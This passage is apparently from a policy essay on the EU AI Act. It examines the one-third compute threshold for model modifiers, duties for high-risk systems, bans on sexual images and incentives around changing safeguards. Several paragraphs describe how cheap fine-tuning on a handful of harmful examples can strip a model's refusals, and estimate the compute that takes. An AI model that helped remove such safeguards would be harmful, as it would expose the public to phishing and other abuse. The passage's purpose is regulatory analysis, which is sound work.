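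Suppliers of models must also agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on what information and technical access they will give it. The exemption for free open-source tools does not cover general-purpose models. This requirement could be difficult for a firm that downloaded an open-weight model and has never had contact with its developer.

Deployers must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level. They may now use sensitive personal data, such as people's ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. This removes one obstacle to the fairness testing described earlier, but doesn't make such testing mandatory.

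### Small changes with large effects

The one-third test measures how much a firm trained a model, which is a poor guide to how much the model's safety changed. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and fine-tuning meant to weaken them needs even less data. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) cites an experiment that compromised a closed model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20. He argues that the most dangerous modifications need negligible computing and calls this a "regulatory blind spot".

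The one-third test in the Commission's guidelines is only an indicator, which leaves some room to cover modifications that use less computing. Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, interprets the guidelines as requiring a case-by-case assessment of whether a change is significant. On that reading, the Commission could decide that removing the safeguards from a very advanced model had significantly changed its systemic risk, even if the removal took very little computing. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. A firm that reads this would reasonably assume that it has none of a provider's duties below the threshold. For a model without systemic risk, removing refusals may not count as a significant change, because it doesn't necessarily make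 the model more general or capable.

The Commission defends the high threshold on the grounds that most developers should be able to build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden. The airline's figures support this. If an attacker trained the same 8-billion-parameter model five times over on ten harmful examples of 500 tokens each, the training would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations, or one four-thousandth of what the airline used for its baggage questions. Any threshold low enough to cover the attacker would also cover the airline and almost every other firm that fine-tunes a model.

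A lower threshold would also do little for safety. The provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has to document its testing, but the guidelines' list of duties doesn't include a test of whether the model still refuses harmful requests. The airline would have to write a summary of its baggage conversations and could still miss that its assistant now helps with phishing emails. Gomes is right about the blind spot, but a rule that required firms to repeat safety tests after any retraining would address it more directly than a lower threshold. Many firms would need help to run such tests, though, and people who remove safeguards on purpose would ignore the rule.

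Other rules still apply below the threshold. If fine-tuning makes recruitment software biased, the high-risk rules cover it. Gomes notes that firms that deploy modified models can also be liable under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. Neither offers much protection against the airline's faulty assistant. Customer service about baggage isn't a high-risk use. Liability gives the airline a reason to be careful, but it helps a phishing victim only after the harm, and only if the victim can trace the harm to the assistant.

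The Omnibus's bans on sexual images depend instead on what a system does and what the deployer intends, so they can apply to a small modification as well as a large one. A provider may not sell a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the banned images "without requiring significant technical modification", unless the system has reasonable safeguards against this. The legislators' examples include refusal training and output filters. A deployer breaks the law only if it uses a system to make such images on purpose, including by getting around the safeguards. The rules leave open whether a few minutes of fine-tuning counts as "significant". If it does, the developer of an open-weight image model may not be responsible for safeguards that almost anyone can remove.

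### Whether the rules discourage changes to safeguards

The rules on general-purpose models give firms almost no reason to avoid changing safeguards, because hardly any modification comes near the threshold. Enforcement has also been light so far. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers only when those discussions are not enough.

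The high-risk rules give firms a stronger reason to leave a system unchanged. A deployer may have to take over the provider's duties if it makes a change the provider didn't plan for, but not if it follows the instructions and changes nothing. Providers have a similar incentive, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start can generally stay there without meeting them, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. A vendor with an old recruitment tool could therefore put off improving the tool's safeguards to avoid a full conformity assessment.

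This caution would prevent some careless changes, such as an employer switching off a bias check that slows down hiring, but also some useful ones. Vendors can reduce the problem by including planned changes in their original assessment, for example by specifying how customers may retrain the software and which tests it must pass afterwards. A customer could then correct a bias against older applicants without becoming the provider. Smaller customers may have little power to get such terms.

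There seems to be no empirical study of whether firms leave safeguards unchanged because of the AI Act. Researchers can't yet observe the effect of Articles 25 and 26, which don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The closest evidence is from studies of fairness testing in regulated industries, reviewed by Deng and colleagues, but those studies concern other laws.

Many firms already run safeguards as supplied because of cost or lack of skill, so the law's effect will be hard to isolate even after 2027. Researchers could compare a single vendor's customers who use its software for recruitment with those who use it for tasks outside the high-risk list. If only the firms using it for recruitment stopped adjusting their safeguards when the rules took effect, the law would be the likely reason.
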